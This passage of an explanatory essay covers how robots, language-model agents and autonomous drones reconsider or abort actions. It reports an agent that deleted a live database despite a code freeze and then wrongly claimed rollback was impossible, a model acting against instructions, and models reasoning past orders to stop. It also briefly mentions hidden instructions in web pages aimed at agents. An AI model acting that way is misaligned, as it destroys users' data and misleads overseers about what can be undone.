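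1. During the current chunk, take new images and start computing the next one.
2. Estimate how many actions the robot will carry out before the result is ready, using the longest recent delay.
3. Freeze those actions, since the robot will have made them whatever the model produces.
4. Generate the rest of the new chunk so that it continues smoothly from the frozen part. The old plan still has some influence on the actions that follow, which fades further ahead.
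5. Switch to the new chunk as soon as it is ready.

In the researchers' tests on real robots, the computation took about 120 milliseconds, or the time of six actions. When they added 200 milliseconds of delay, as a larger model or a distant server might, the total grew to 320 milliseconds, or about 16 actions. The frozen actions create a point of no return that comes from computing time instead of momentum. People need a little over 200 milliseconds to cancel a movement they are about to make.

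The researchers first tested real-time chunking on 12 simulated tasks that involved throwing, catching and balancing, with 2,048 trials for each setting. Its performance fell less than that of the alternatives as the delay grew. It also solved more tasks when it replanned more often, so the smoother joins between plans made frequent replanning worthwhile.

They then tested two-armed robots on six household and office tasks:

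- lighting a candle with a match
- plugging in both ends of a network cable
- making a bed
- folding a shirt
- folding assorted laundry
- putting dishes in a sink

The robots made ten attempts for each combination of task, method and delay, or 480 in all. The main measure was how much of a task they completed per unit of time. This rate did not fall with real-time chunking, even with 200 milliseconds of added delay, but it fell steadily as the delay grew for robots that paused between chunks. A third method, which averages overlapping chunks, shook the arms so badly with 100 milliseconds of added delay that it triggered their protective stop.

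Most of the tasks allowed robots to try again, so often those that paused reached a similar final score. The candle task did not allow retries, and there real-time chunking had a large advantage in the final score as well.

The experiment is good evidence that a robot can move smoothly despite a slow model, but weaker evidence about how it reacts to surprises. The robots still carried out at least 25 actions between observations. By Lu and colleagues' formula, the robots' average reaction time would have been about 0.36 seconds, compared with 0.39 seconds for robots that paused. None of the six tasks included anything that moved on its own, so the experiment didn't test whether a robot would stop for a person.

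The half-second interval is also partly a choice, because engineers give up some reaction speed for steadier movement. Lu and colleagues calculate that a closely related model, on a fast graphics card, could use a new observation after every three actions and react in 130 milliseconds on average.

### Newer ways to react within a chunk

Later methods have been compared mainly in simulation. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran several of them on 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, with ten attempts at each. The longest delay was 20 actions, or 0.4 seconds at 50 actions a second:

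| Method | Success with no delay | Success with a delay of 20 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to each new chunk when it is ready | about 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | about 75% | about 20% |
| Small network that corrects every action | about 70% | about 58% |

The steep fall for real-time chunking seems to contradict the tests on real robots, where a delay of 16 actions made no difference. Agouzoul used a different model and had the robot carry out all 50 actions of each chunk. Black and colleagues require the chunks to overlap, so the comparison may have disadvantaged their method.

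The correcting network did best at long delays because it uses the latest image at every step, even while the large model is still computing. It can adjust each movement, but the plan stays the same until the next chunk.

Lu and colleagues speed up the large model that controls the robot. The models they study refine a whole chunk of actions in about ten rounds before the robot can move. Their method finishes the first action in one round and sends it to the robot while the model is still refining the rest. On a slower graphics card, this cut one model's average reaction time from 600 to 229 milliseconds. In a table-tennis test with another model, a robot that paused to compute failed to respond to the ball, while the new method scored best.

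How fast a robot reacts can also depend on which sensor detects the change. *πR²* (2026) describes a model that uses the arm's current position at every update but works from older images. The model scored between 0.42 and 0.45 at three levels of delay, while a later version of real-time chunking fell from 0.36 to 0.19. A robot built this way should respond quickly when someone pushes its arm, but more slowly when someone walks towards it.

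Other methods vary how long the robot acts before it looks again, which amounts to giving it a reconsideration policy. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) describes one that shortens the chunk of actions when the model is uncertain about them, and others that learn the best length from success and failure. *Continue or Replan?* (2026) trains a small network to estimate, for each action in the chunk, whether the robot should continue after it. The network makes all these estimates when the model issues the chunk, so it can't shorten the chunk if something unexpected happens partway through.

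*Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) gives examples of both kinds of failure from a real arm stacking cubes. When the arm looked again after every 5 actions, it grasped a cube but stalled before moving it. When it looked after every 50, it missed the cube and carried on with the stacking motion anyway, which is a robot's version of plan continuation. With a variable interval, it realigned itself and stacked the cube. These single examples don't show how often each failure happens.

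None of these methods reconsiders the task. *ω-0* (2026), a model for humanoid robots, predicts 25 actions, carries out 8 and then takes a new image. But it encodes the written instruction once, at the start of a run, and reuses that encoding each time it plans. If the instruction no longer makes sense, the robot will still plan new actions to follow it.

### Safety monitors and the Simplex architecture

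Nobody can yet prove that a large learned model will always move a robot safely. A *safety monitor*, a simple and separately checked program that can override a more complex controller, is a way of using such a model without that proof. The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, which *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) divides into these parts:

- **Complex controller:** does the job well but may contain mistakes.
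- **Backup controller:** does little except keep the machine safe, and is simple enough to verify.
- **Decision module:** checks the complex controller's commands and decides which controller is in charge.

The decision module relies on the set of *recoverable* states, from which the backup controller can keep the machine within its safety limits indefinitely. For some machines, engineers can describe this set with a single formula, xᵀPx < 1, where x is the state and P is a table of numbers they worked out beforehand. The module then needs only one quick calculation to check whether a state is recoverable.

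Switching at the edge of the set would be too late, because the machine keeps moving between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives a common rule, which is to shrink the set by the most the state could change in one cycle and switch as soon as the machine leaves the smaller set.

A car moving at 20 m/s towards an obstacle, with a backup controller that brakes at 7 m/s², is in a recoverable state if the obstacle is at least 28.6 metres away. If the module checks every 0.05 seconds, the car could travel another metre before the next check. If a faulty complex controller accelerated at 3 m/s² during that time, the stopping distance would grow to 29 metres. The module therefore has to switch to the backup controller at 30 metres. If the complex controller was about to brake at 29 metres, the car would have stopped in time anyway, and the switch was a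 false intervention.

A wider margin produces more false interventions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* notes that quick checks of this kind become conservative when the mathematics behind them is restrictive. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a self-driving car's system instead calculates every position the car could reach in the next moments, and switches to a backup controller if any of them overlaps an obstacle or a position that another vehicle could reach. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, run checks during operation instead of proving the backup controller safe in advance, much as contingency planning does. In one of their case studies, this prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave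 unsafe commands.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested a close relative of Simplex on a simulated robot arm. Instead of switching controllers, this monitor alters any command that would bring the arm too close to a hazard. It represents the gripper, wrist and forearm as five ellipsoids (stretched spheres) and the hazard as another, and keeps them apart. Averaged over six patterns of hazard movement, the runs ended as follows:

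| Outcome | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 65.62% | 27.27% |
| Task completed without a collision | 29.35% | 50.43% |
| No collision, but task not completed (the remainder) | 5.03% | 22.30% |

Any task that failed only because of a false intervention is in the bottom row, so such failures account for at most 22.3% of runs. The true share is probably much lower. Collisions fell by 38 percentage points while safe completions rose by only 21, which suggests that in most of the bottom-row runs the arm would have hit the hazard without the monitor. The table doesn't show false interventions that only slowed the arm. The monitor greatly reduced collisions, but more than a quarter of the runs that used it still ended in one.

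The monitor's check takes about 2 milliseconds, while the model needs at least 177 to produce a new chunk, so the monitor can re-examine every command long before the model could plan again. The monitor fits an ellipsoid to the hazard from camera data at the start of each run. It can follow that hazard as it moves, but it would have no ellipsoid for a second one that arrived later.

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a monitor that also fits its objects once at the start, and makes an emergency stop if it finds no safe command. *CarryOn* (2026) rebuilds its list of obstacles from current images for each chunk. The robot carries out only the safe first part of the chunk, or its arm retreats slightly if even the first action is unsafe. *CarryOn* can therefore account for a new object, but only when the next chunk is due.

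### What each design can reopen

The times below come from the examples and tests above, and other machines will differ.

| Design | What it can reopen | How often | What it cannot reopen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receding-horizon control | The whole path | Every cycle (50 milliseconds at 20 cycles a second) | The objective, the limits and the list of objects |
| Contingency planning | Whether to make the next move or stop | Every cycle | The definition of a safe stop, and the predictions behind it |
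| Action chunks with pauses (*π0*) | The next half-second of movement | About every 0.57 seconds | The rest of the current chunk, and the instruction |
| Real-time chunking | Everything after the frozen actions | About every 0.5 seconds in the tests on real robots | The next 120 milliseconds or more of movement, and the instruction |
| Chunks with a correcting network | Details of each movement | Every action (20 milliseconds at 50 a second) | The underlying plan until the next chunk, and the instruction |
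| Simplex architecture | Which controller is in charge | Every cycle | The recoverable set and the backup controller's single aim |
| Agarwal's monitor | Each command to the arm | Every command, in about 2 milliseconds | The choice of hazard to avoid, and the task |

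## Language-model agents: revising an answer and stopping a task

A *language-model agent* is a language model inside a program that lets it act, for example by editing files, searching the web or running commands. A robot that folds laundry keeps planning movements even when its instruction no longer makes sense. A language-model agent should be more able to notice the problem, because it rereads its instruction before every step.

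### A loop made of text

In its simplest form, the agent works as follows:

1. The program sends the model all the text so far, which includes the instructions, the model's own earlier messages and the results of its earlier actions.
2. The model writes the next piece of text. This may contain a *tool call*, which is a request to run a command or query a database, say.
3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text.
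4. The loop returns to step 1, until the model writes a final answer or the program stops it.

The model can drop its plan at any step by writing a different next message, so the agent could reassess at every step. But unlike the belief-desire-intention loop, the agent's loop has no separate step for deciding whether to reconsider, so whether the agent reassesses depends on what the model writes.

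The text also mixes evidence with guesses. Suppose an agent debugging some software writes early on that the fault is in the code that reads dates, then edits that code, and the test still fails. The model's input now includes both the failed test and its earlier statement about the dates, which isn't marked as a guess. A language model generates each word to fit the text before it, so that statement makes the agent more likely to keep editing the date code when it should drop the assumption. Uber's software in Tempe had the opposite problem of discarding evidence it should have kept.

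### Answers given too early

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much early assumptions matter. They split each of 600 instructions into pieces, and a second model played the user, revealing at most one piece per message. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic.

One of the problems asks how long it will take Jay to have 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it gets the piece about melting will give three hours. With the melting, Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours, so the model has to replace its answer.

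The researchers tested 15 models, among them OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When a model got all the pieces of an instruction as a list in one message, it scored about 95% as well as it did on the original instruction, so splitting the instruction lost little information. When the pieces came one at a time, scores fell by 39% on average. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the rest.

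The models' scores in their best runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs of the same instruction more than doubled, so the models had not simply become worse at the tasks. They often finished well if they happened to start well, but rarely recovered from a bad start.

In the programming and arithmetic tasks, conversations ended with an average score of 30.9 out of 100 when the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the exchange, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Answering early should have helped in one respect, because it allowed more attempts and the simulation ended as soon as one was right. The researchers didn't control when the models answered, though, and some problems may have made both early answers and mistakes more likely.

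A smaller test on four of the tasks gives more direct evidence. Laban and colleagues ran the conversation as before and then repeated every piece in a final message:

| How the model got the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message, in a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

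In both the top and bottom rows, the last message contains everything the model needs. In the bottom row, that message follows a conversation that includes the model's own failed answers, which lowers the score by 14 to 18 points. When an exchange with a model has gone wrong, putting the whole request into a new conversation may therefore work better than continuing to correct the old one.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute this explanation. They attribute the loss to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, not to a lack of ability, and report that a method aimed at this gap greatly reduced the loss in a range of models. Their account is plausible for the early messages, which are ambiguous, but it explains the bottom row less well. Repeating all the pieces should remove most of the ambiguity,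 yet doing so recovered only about half of what the two models had lost.

### A first answer and a second opinion

In these conversations, the models gave too little weight to new information, but under other conditions they give it too much. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports both errors in a single experiment modelled on the human studies of changes of mind.

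The model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the scores it gave each option. A second prompt then offered advice from a fictional second model and stated that model's accuracy, both of which the researchers set. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The prompt also either showed the model its first answer or hid it, a comparison that can't be run on people because they remember what they chose.

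The detailed results are for Google's Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model, which answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 conditions. It changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when that answer was visible. When the advice disagreed with the first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer, and its confidence was about 21 percentage points too high, although it had received no new information.

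One possible explanation is that Gemma just copied the earlier answer. To check, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and then replaced its answer in the record with the wrong one. Averaged over all the kinds of advice, Gemma switched away from the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials, so it wasn't merely copying, but it kept an obviously wrong answer in the rest.

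In another variation, the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, and the effect disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The wording of the answer was the same, so the effect depended on which model was supposed to have written it.

Gemma's other error was to overreact to disagreement. With two options, Bayes' rule gives a simple policy, which is to switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than one's own confidence. The table compares that policy with what Gemma did when its first answer was hidden:

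| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switch below this confidence, by Bayes' rule | Gemma usually switched below this confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Advice from an adviser who is right 50% of the time carries no information, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 in Wald's test. Gemma still gave up answers it was 70% sure of when that adviser disagreed. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should under Bayes' rule, while advice that agreed had roughly the right effect.

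This is the reverse of the confirmation bias that Rollwage and colleagues found in people, who gave contrary evidence less weight once they were confident. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the evidence was moving dots for the people and advice for the models. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training models on human preferences may encourage them to defer.

When Gemma could see its first answer and the advice disagreed with it, the two errors partly cancelled, leaving its confidence only about 9 points too high on average. A developer who tested only that condition might conclude that the model weighed advice quite well, and would be surprised when a prompt change removed one error but not the other.

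GPT-4o and o1-preview also favoured answers they could see, while a small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested 19 models for a similar bias when evaluating options and concluded that it can occur. Kumaran and colleagues report in the 2026 version of their paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, that both errors occur across diverse models and carry over from factual questions to reasoning tasks.

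### Information that arrives during the work

An agent may also get new information while the model is still deciding on its next step. Models that reason at length can spend minutes on a hard problem, and the user may notice a mistake in the request during that time. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens if the model receives the correction immediately.

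The researchers changed a detail in each of a set of mathematics and programming problems and had a model start on the altered version. They stopped the model partway through its reasoning, inserted a correction, and let it continue. In one problem, a jury gives each band a score from 0 to some maximum, and the correction is that scores start at 1. The system prompt had told the models to expect such updates and use them.

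The main tests used three models that anyone can download: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. Accuracy fell by up to 60%, and it fell most when the correction came late. By then the model had written thousands of words based on the wrong detail and had less reasoning left in which to fix its answer.

Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the errors after a correction to "self-doubt". The term is a little misleading, since the models' reasoning questioned the correction. In the jury problem, a model went back and forth between the original statement and the update, as if it had to work out which was correct. GPT-OSS-20B did this much less than the other two models.

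The researchers also tried adding a short passage after each correction, written as though the model had produced it. In it, the model has checked that the update came from the user and now needs to revise its reasoning. This eliminated the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on competition mathematics and programming. Revising also usually took less computation than starting again. Writing the passage in the model's own voice may help, since Gemma gave so much weight to answers that appeared to be its own.

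I would hesitate to use this remedy in an agent. Agents read web pages and files written by strangers, who can hide instructions in them, so an agent has good reason to question an update that arrives mid-task. A passage that marks every update as genuine would also mark the false ones. It would be safer for the surrounding program to check where each update came from and mark only those the user sent.

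Wu and colleagues also tested orders to stop or hurry. When they closed the section in which a model reasons and required an answer, some models kept reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its normal length. In programming tasks, these models reasoned in the code comments. When told to hurry, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B sometimes stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy on the harder problems by up to 30%.

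The program that runs an agent can stop it much more reliably, by not carrying out the next tool call. But stopping between two steps can do harm. If an agent moving customer records has deleted the old copy but not yet written the new one, stopping is worse than continuing. That moment is a point of no return in the sense used earlier, even though the program could have withheld any single command.

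All three experiments used short tasks, and mostly models from 2024 and 2025. Wu and colleagues could not interrupt the reasoning of closed models, because the companies that sell them don't offer that access. They describe their attempt with the newer GPT-5.4-Mini as only a rough substitute. Newer models may well do better, so the percentages may not apply to them. But the 2026 papers suggest that the problems persist in models released after those in which researchers first measured them, and newer agents still take their own earlier text as input at every step.

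### Goals without rules for dropping them

An agent's program could make up for some of these weaknesses by keeping its own record of the goal and the conditions for giving it up. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) looked for such records by comparing ten older designs for intelligent software, including belief-desire-intention agents, with eight current frameworks for building agents and 42 more specialised systems.

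They found that current agents can revise their plans, and that a few experimental ones keep explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. They did not find a general set of rules that works across agents for when to continue with a goal, reconsider it, hand it over, suspend it or abandon it. Many frameworks can save an agent's state and resume later, or pass a task to another agent, but a saved state doesn't include the reason for the goal or the events that should end it.

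Fan and Lan propose that the program keep a record for each goal, containing:

- the goal and the reason for it
- the current plan
- the condition for continuing
- the events that should trigger reconsideration
- who may change the goal, and whether it has ended

The model could then suggest a new method without being able to change the goal unnoticed.

They describe two opposite failures that such a record might prevent. The agent may gradually drift from its goal over a long task, or it may settle too early on an approach that is consistent but wrong, as in the split-up conversations. A rule against drift could make the second failure worse if it made the agent keep its method as well as its goal, so it makes sense to separate the two failures.

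Fan and Lan survey designs and don't claim that the older mechanisms would make agents work better. A single coder made their classifications, which are provisional. Companies may also have built such rules privately, even if none appear in the sample.

### Plans, reflection, confirmation and rollback

Developers meanwhile use several partial remedies. There is more evidence about how these work than about how much they help.

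In a *plan-then-act* design, the model writes a plan before acting, so the program can compare each action with it. Fan and Lan's Cognitive Control Architecture, a security design, stores the intended task as a graph and sends any action that departs from it for review. GraSP sets conditions that must hold before and after each step. If a step fails, it tries a limited number of repairs and then makes a new plan. Conditions like these work as a reversal threshold because the developer decides in advance what counts as evidence against the plan. Without them, a written plan is just more of the model's own text and may make the agent more likely to continue with it.

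A *reflection* step asks the model to criticise its work before it goes on. Kumaran's experiment gives a reason to doubt that this helps when the model only rereads its answer, because Gemma never changed an answer without new information. A failed test or an error message provides such information, and systems such as Reflexion use failures to change what the agent does later. Developers could also give the work to a second model, or present it to the first as someone else's, which removed the bias in Gemma's multiple-choice answers. However, the experiment didn't involve agents with long tasks.

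*Confirmation* means that the program holds back certain actions until a person approves them. Tileworld's formula for the value of reconsidering shows which actions should require approval. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a deletion is a mistake, rebuilding the data would take 40 hours, and asking takes two minutes. Asking saves an average of 24 minutes, far more than the time it takes. If a backup could restore the data in ten minutes, asking would save only six seconds on average, and the agent might as well go ahead.

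If a program asks about everything, people will also learn to approve its requests without reading them, much as uneventful laps in Tempe made it seem safe to look away from the road. Therefore, some systems, including KnowNo in Fan and Lan's review, ask only when they are uncertain. KnowNo's usefulness depends on how well its uncertainty estimate matches the real chance of a mistake.

Approval can go out of date too. *Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) describes an assistant that plans in the evening to wish the user luck with an interview the next morning. If the user then mentions that the interview has been cancelled, a simple timer would still send the message. Yang's design checks every planned message against the latest conversation before sending it. The same check would suit an approved deletion that has been waiting in a queue for an hour.

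*Rollback* returns something, such as an agent's text or a database, to an earlier state. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, can save checkpoints of an agent's state. Shepherd, an experimental system, can reverse a run or branch off from an earlier point in it. Going back can remove a mistaken assumption from the text, whereas adding a correction at the end leaves it there. In Laban's test, starting afresh with the full list of requirements worked much better than repeating the list at the end of a failed conversation. But restoring the agent's text doesn't restore a database the agent has changed, which needs its own backup, and no backup can recall an email or a payment.

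### The Replit database

An incident in July 2025 involved nearly all of these remedies. Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent made by Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing it. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, posted about the work on X as he went.

After about nine days, Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. He had declared a freeze, telling the agent to make no more changes without permission. In screenshots he posted, the agent acknowledged the freeze and wrote that it had run a database command after seeing empty query results and had "panicked".

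That explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because the model wrote it afterwards, in reply to an angry user, from the same text that anyone else could read. The record does show that the instruction was available to the agent when it acted, so missing information wasn't the problem. The freeze existed only as text, which could make the agent less likely to run the command, but nothing in the program prevented it from doing so.

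The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He tried one anyway, and it restored the data. The deletion was therefore reversible, but in practice it would have been permanent if he had accepted the agent's answer. Lemkin reconsidered even though that answer gave him no reason to, and the attempt was worth making because it risked so little.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He said the company had begun to separate the databases agents use during development from live ones, and was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. He also said Replit already kept backups that could restore a whole project, which the agent had evidently not taken into account.

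In July 2026 OpenAI also described a long-running model that had acted against its instructions. With separate databases, an agent that runs the wrong command during development deletes only a copy, but the separation doesn't make a model any more likely to obey a freeze or reconsider a command.

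## Attack drones and the legal duty to call off an attack

Killing someone by mistake can't be undone, so any reassessment of an armed attack has to happen before impact. The laws of war require attackers to call off an attack once it becomes clear that it would be unlawful. Some drones now attack without a radio link to an operator, so only their software could detect that the situation has changed.

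### Whether machines can hesitate

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the 'Right for Machine Hesitation'*, Almeida, Mendonça and Filgueiras (2025) accept that a machine may run several checks before it acts, but hold that it "cannot pause for ethical reflection". A program that stops, checks again and changes course would not satisfy them. By hesitation they seem to mean asking whether to kill the person at all, as well as whether he is the right target.

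This claim is stronger than the common answer and harder to refute. A soldier may hold fire even though the order is lawful and the target is correct, because of a consideration that the order left out. This is closer to model revision than to updating. Drone software that compares camera images with a list of target types cannot do this. A language model might decline an order on ethical grounds, because developers train such models to refuse some requests, but a critic could reply that it was only following its training. Measuring error rates would not settle that disagreement.

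Almeida and his co-authors don't show how often soldiers hesitate in this way, or how often their hesitation spares anyone. They also argue that autonomous weapons change the people around them, who may stop hesitating too. Targeting software that still requires human approval gives this some support. Schwarz and Renic, two critics of autonomous weapons, cite a system that let people approve up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. An officer working at that pace can in principle still hesitate but has almost no time to, so the worry also applies to some weapons that require human approval.

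### What Ramos's mistake supports

Ramos holds that AI computes but does not judge, and he argues from a mistake of his own. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

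This case is an odd argument for leaving such decisions to people, because a person made the wrong decision here. It also doesn't show a failure to reconsider, because all the reports agreed and Ramos had no grounds to reconsider until a panicked call came over the radio, after the shots had landed.

The three reports may not have been independent. If each was ten times as likely with the enemy at that spot as without, three independent reports would multiply the odds that the enemy was there by 1,000. But if the machine-gunners were looking at the same movement as the snipers, their confirmation added little. The intercepts showed that the enemy was somewhere near, but not that the figures in the scopes were the enemy. Together, the reports might have raised the odds by little more than a factor of ten. Ramos doesn't say how independent they were, and a program that simply multiplied the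 three factors would also have fired.

He concedes that software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He objects to letting the machine decide, but only in close combat on the ground. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

Ramos mainly argues that software can't reliably infer people's intentions. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and software that matches pixels against learned patterns may give all four the same label. He considers this a structural limit that more data won't remove. The 2009 accident isn't evidence for or against this, because it depended on who was where, not on what anyone intended.

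Ramos told his commander immediately that the decision had been his. A weapon cannot take responsibility in this way, and if it picks its own target, it may be hard to find a person who could truthfully say the decision was theirs.

### How reliable people are

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023), a professor of international law, argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger under control. He expects the weapons to eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. He also thinks that when a weapon kills, the people who gave it its targeting rules made the decision to kill, because the weapon only carries out those rules.

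The crew of the Vincennes, who reported a descent while their displays showed a climb, are a good example of the soldiers he has in mind. People on this side of the debate often cite a figure from CNA, an American research organisation, which attributed about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, such as mistaking a civilian for a combatant. Some writers misreport this as half of all civilian casualties in the war, which is far too high because insurgents caused most of them.

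Even the correct version gives only the share of harm that began with a mistake about identity. It is not an error rate, because it leaves out all the times when soldiers identified people correctly or held their fire. It is evidence that misidentification matters a great deal, but not that a machine would have done better.

Schwarz and Renic reply that no critic they know of thinks soldiers are mostly good or rational. They accuse Heller of scrutinising people much more closely than machines. The object-recognition accuracy of 94.78% that he cites comes from a company's own material. Another figure, nearly 95% for detecting weapons, comes from a promotional video for a product meant to detect concealed guns in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

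Even if a detector kept its 95% accuracy in a war zone, that might not be enough. Suppose it is right about 95% of armed people and 95% of unarmed people, and one person in twenty is armed. Out of 400 people, it would correctly flag 19 of the 20 armed people and wrongly flag 19 of the 380 unarmed people, so half of the people it flagged would be unarmed.

Soldiers make such errors too. *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), a Small Wars Journal essay by the retired general Eric Wesley and Aaron Poynton, who heads a defence-technology company, compares human and machine accuracy. A young tank gunner could once count as ready for battle after correctly identifying 80% of the vehicles on flash cards, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks. The two tests may not have been equally hard, and flash cards are a poor substitute for battlefield smoke, camouflage and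 deception. Both tests also measure only the first identification, and an attack on a correctly identified target can become unlawful before the weapon arrives.

### Article 57 and surrender

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, deals with such changes. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that:

- the target is not a military objective
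- the target has special protection, as a hospital normally does
- the attack can be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the direct military advantage.

Article 41 separately forbids attacks on people who are out of the fight. This includes anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender or is too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they don't keep fighting or try to escape. A soldier who was a lawful target can therefore gain protection within a few seconds.

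The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the duty to call off an attack as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty. In the ICRC's version of the rule, each side must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack.

These duties fall on people, who can't always recall what they have launched. An artillery crew can't call back a shell, yet armies may still fire shells lawfully. The danger is limited because little time passes between the last look at the target and the impact. Suppose civilians arrive at a crossroads at random, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that someone arrives before impact is about 6% for a shell that takes 40 seconds to land, and about 95% for a drone that flies for half an hour after anyone last looked.

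Article 57 doesn't specify to whom the problem must become apparent. If a drone sends nothing back, a change at the target may never become apparent to anyone, and on a narrow reading the attackers have done nothing wrong. That reading would give armies a reason to avoid monitoring their targets. The article opens with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians, which fits better with the view that attackers can't escape the duty to call off an attack by choosing a weapon that keeps them unaware of such changes. How much sensing this requires is less clear, especially where jamming makes a radio link impossible.

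### What a weapon would need to call off its own attack

Without a link, the attackers can still build the ability to call off an attack into the weapon itself. The weapon would first need to keep sensing the target and its surroundings, because a camera that follows only a fuel tank may miss someone walking towards the tank.

The time to call off an attack can be very short. Suppose a small fixed-wing drone approaches at 30 metres per second, and its software can recognise a person from 200 metres. If it banks at 45 degrees, it has to start turning about 68 metres from the target to pass 30 metres to one side. That leaves about 130 metres, or 4.4 seconds, to notice the person and break off. At ten images a second the software gets 44 images, but they all share the same smoke and shadows, so they count as far fewer independent readings in Wald's test.

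The software would also need a category for whatever has changed. A program that has only learned to recognise military vehicles can become less confident that it sees one, but it can't conclude that the crew has climbed out to surrender. Heller thinks recognising surrender involves "little more than object recognition". This may be true of a white flag, but it is less convincing for a wounded man, who may be lying in the same position as a man taking cover. Schwarz and Renic point out that software still has difficulty recognising human actions, because people differ, the viewpoint changes and bad weather spoils the image.

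The law gives no number for the reversal threshold, so somebody has to set one. If killing a protected person is 20 times as bad as letting a lawful target go, the drone should break off once the chance that the target is protected passes 1 in 21, or about 5%. If a drone starts its attack at 98% confidence that the target is lawful, the odds are 49 to 1. A single observation that counts against this by a factor of 2.5 brings the odds below 20 to 1, and the drone should turn away. People in the handle experiments reversed only when contrary evidence went past even odds, but a drone should reverse well before that point.

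An enemy who knows that a drone has a low threshold for calling off an attack can exploit it, a problem Tileworld's agents never faced. In Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. If soldiers learned that drones turn away from raised hands, some would raise their hands and keep fighting. The law forbids feigned surrender, but a designer who expected it would be tempted to raise the threshold, which would endanger people who really were surrendering.

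Finally, the drone needs a way to abort. It could climb away, fly home, or disarm its warhead and come down somewhere empty. Over a city there may be nowhere empty, and a drone that swerves away from one group of people may hit another. Like the Cruise car's pull-over, this fallback is safe only to the extent that the designers' assumptions about the machine's surroundings are correct.

### Deciding before launch

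A commander can settle much of this in advance. Wesley and Poynton imagine a commander who authorises a weapon to attack enemy armoured vehicles inside a fixed area for one hour, and who sets the confidence level required to attack and the conditions for aborting. They ask whether another person, who may have been awake for 18 hours and have no time to check independently, must still click "approve" in the final second. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, likewise urges the Pentagon not to fixate on what an operator can do after activating the weapon, and to define what appropriate human judgment means throughout the process.

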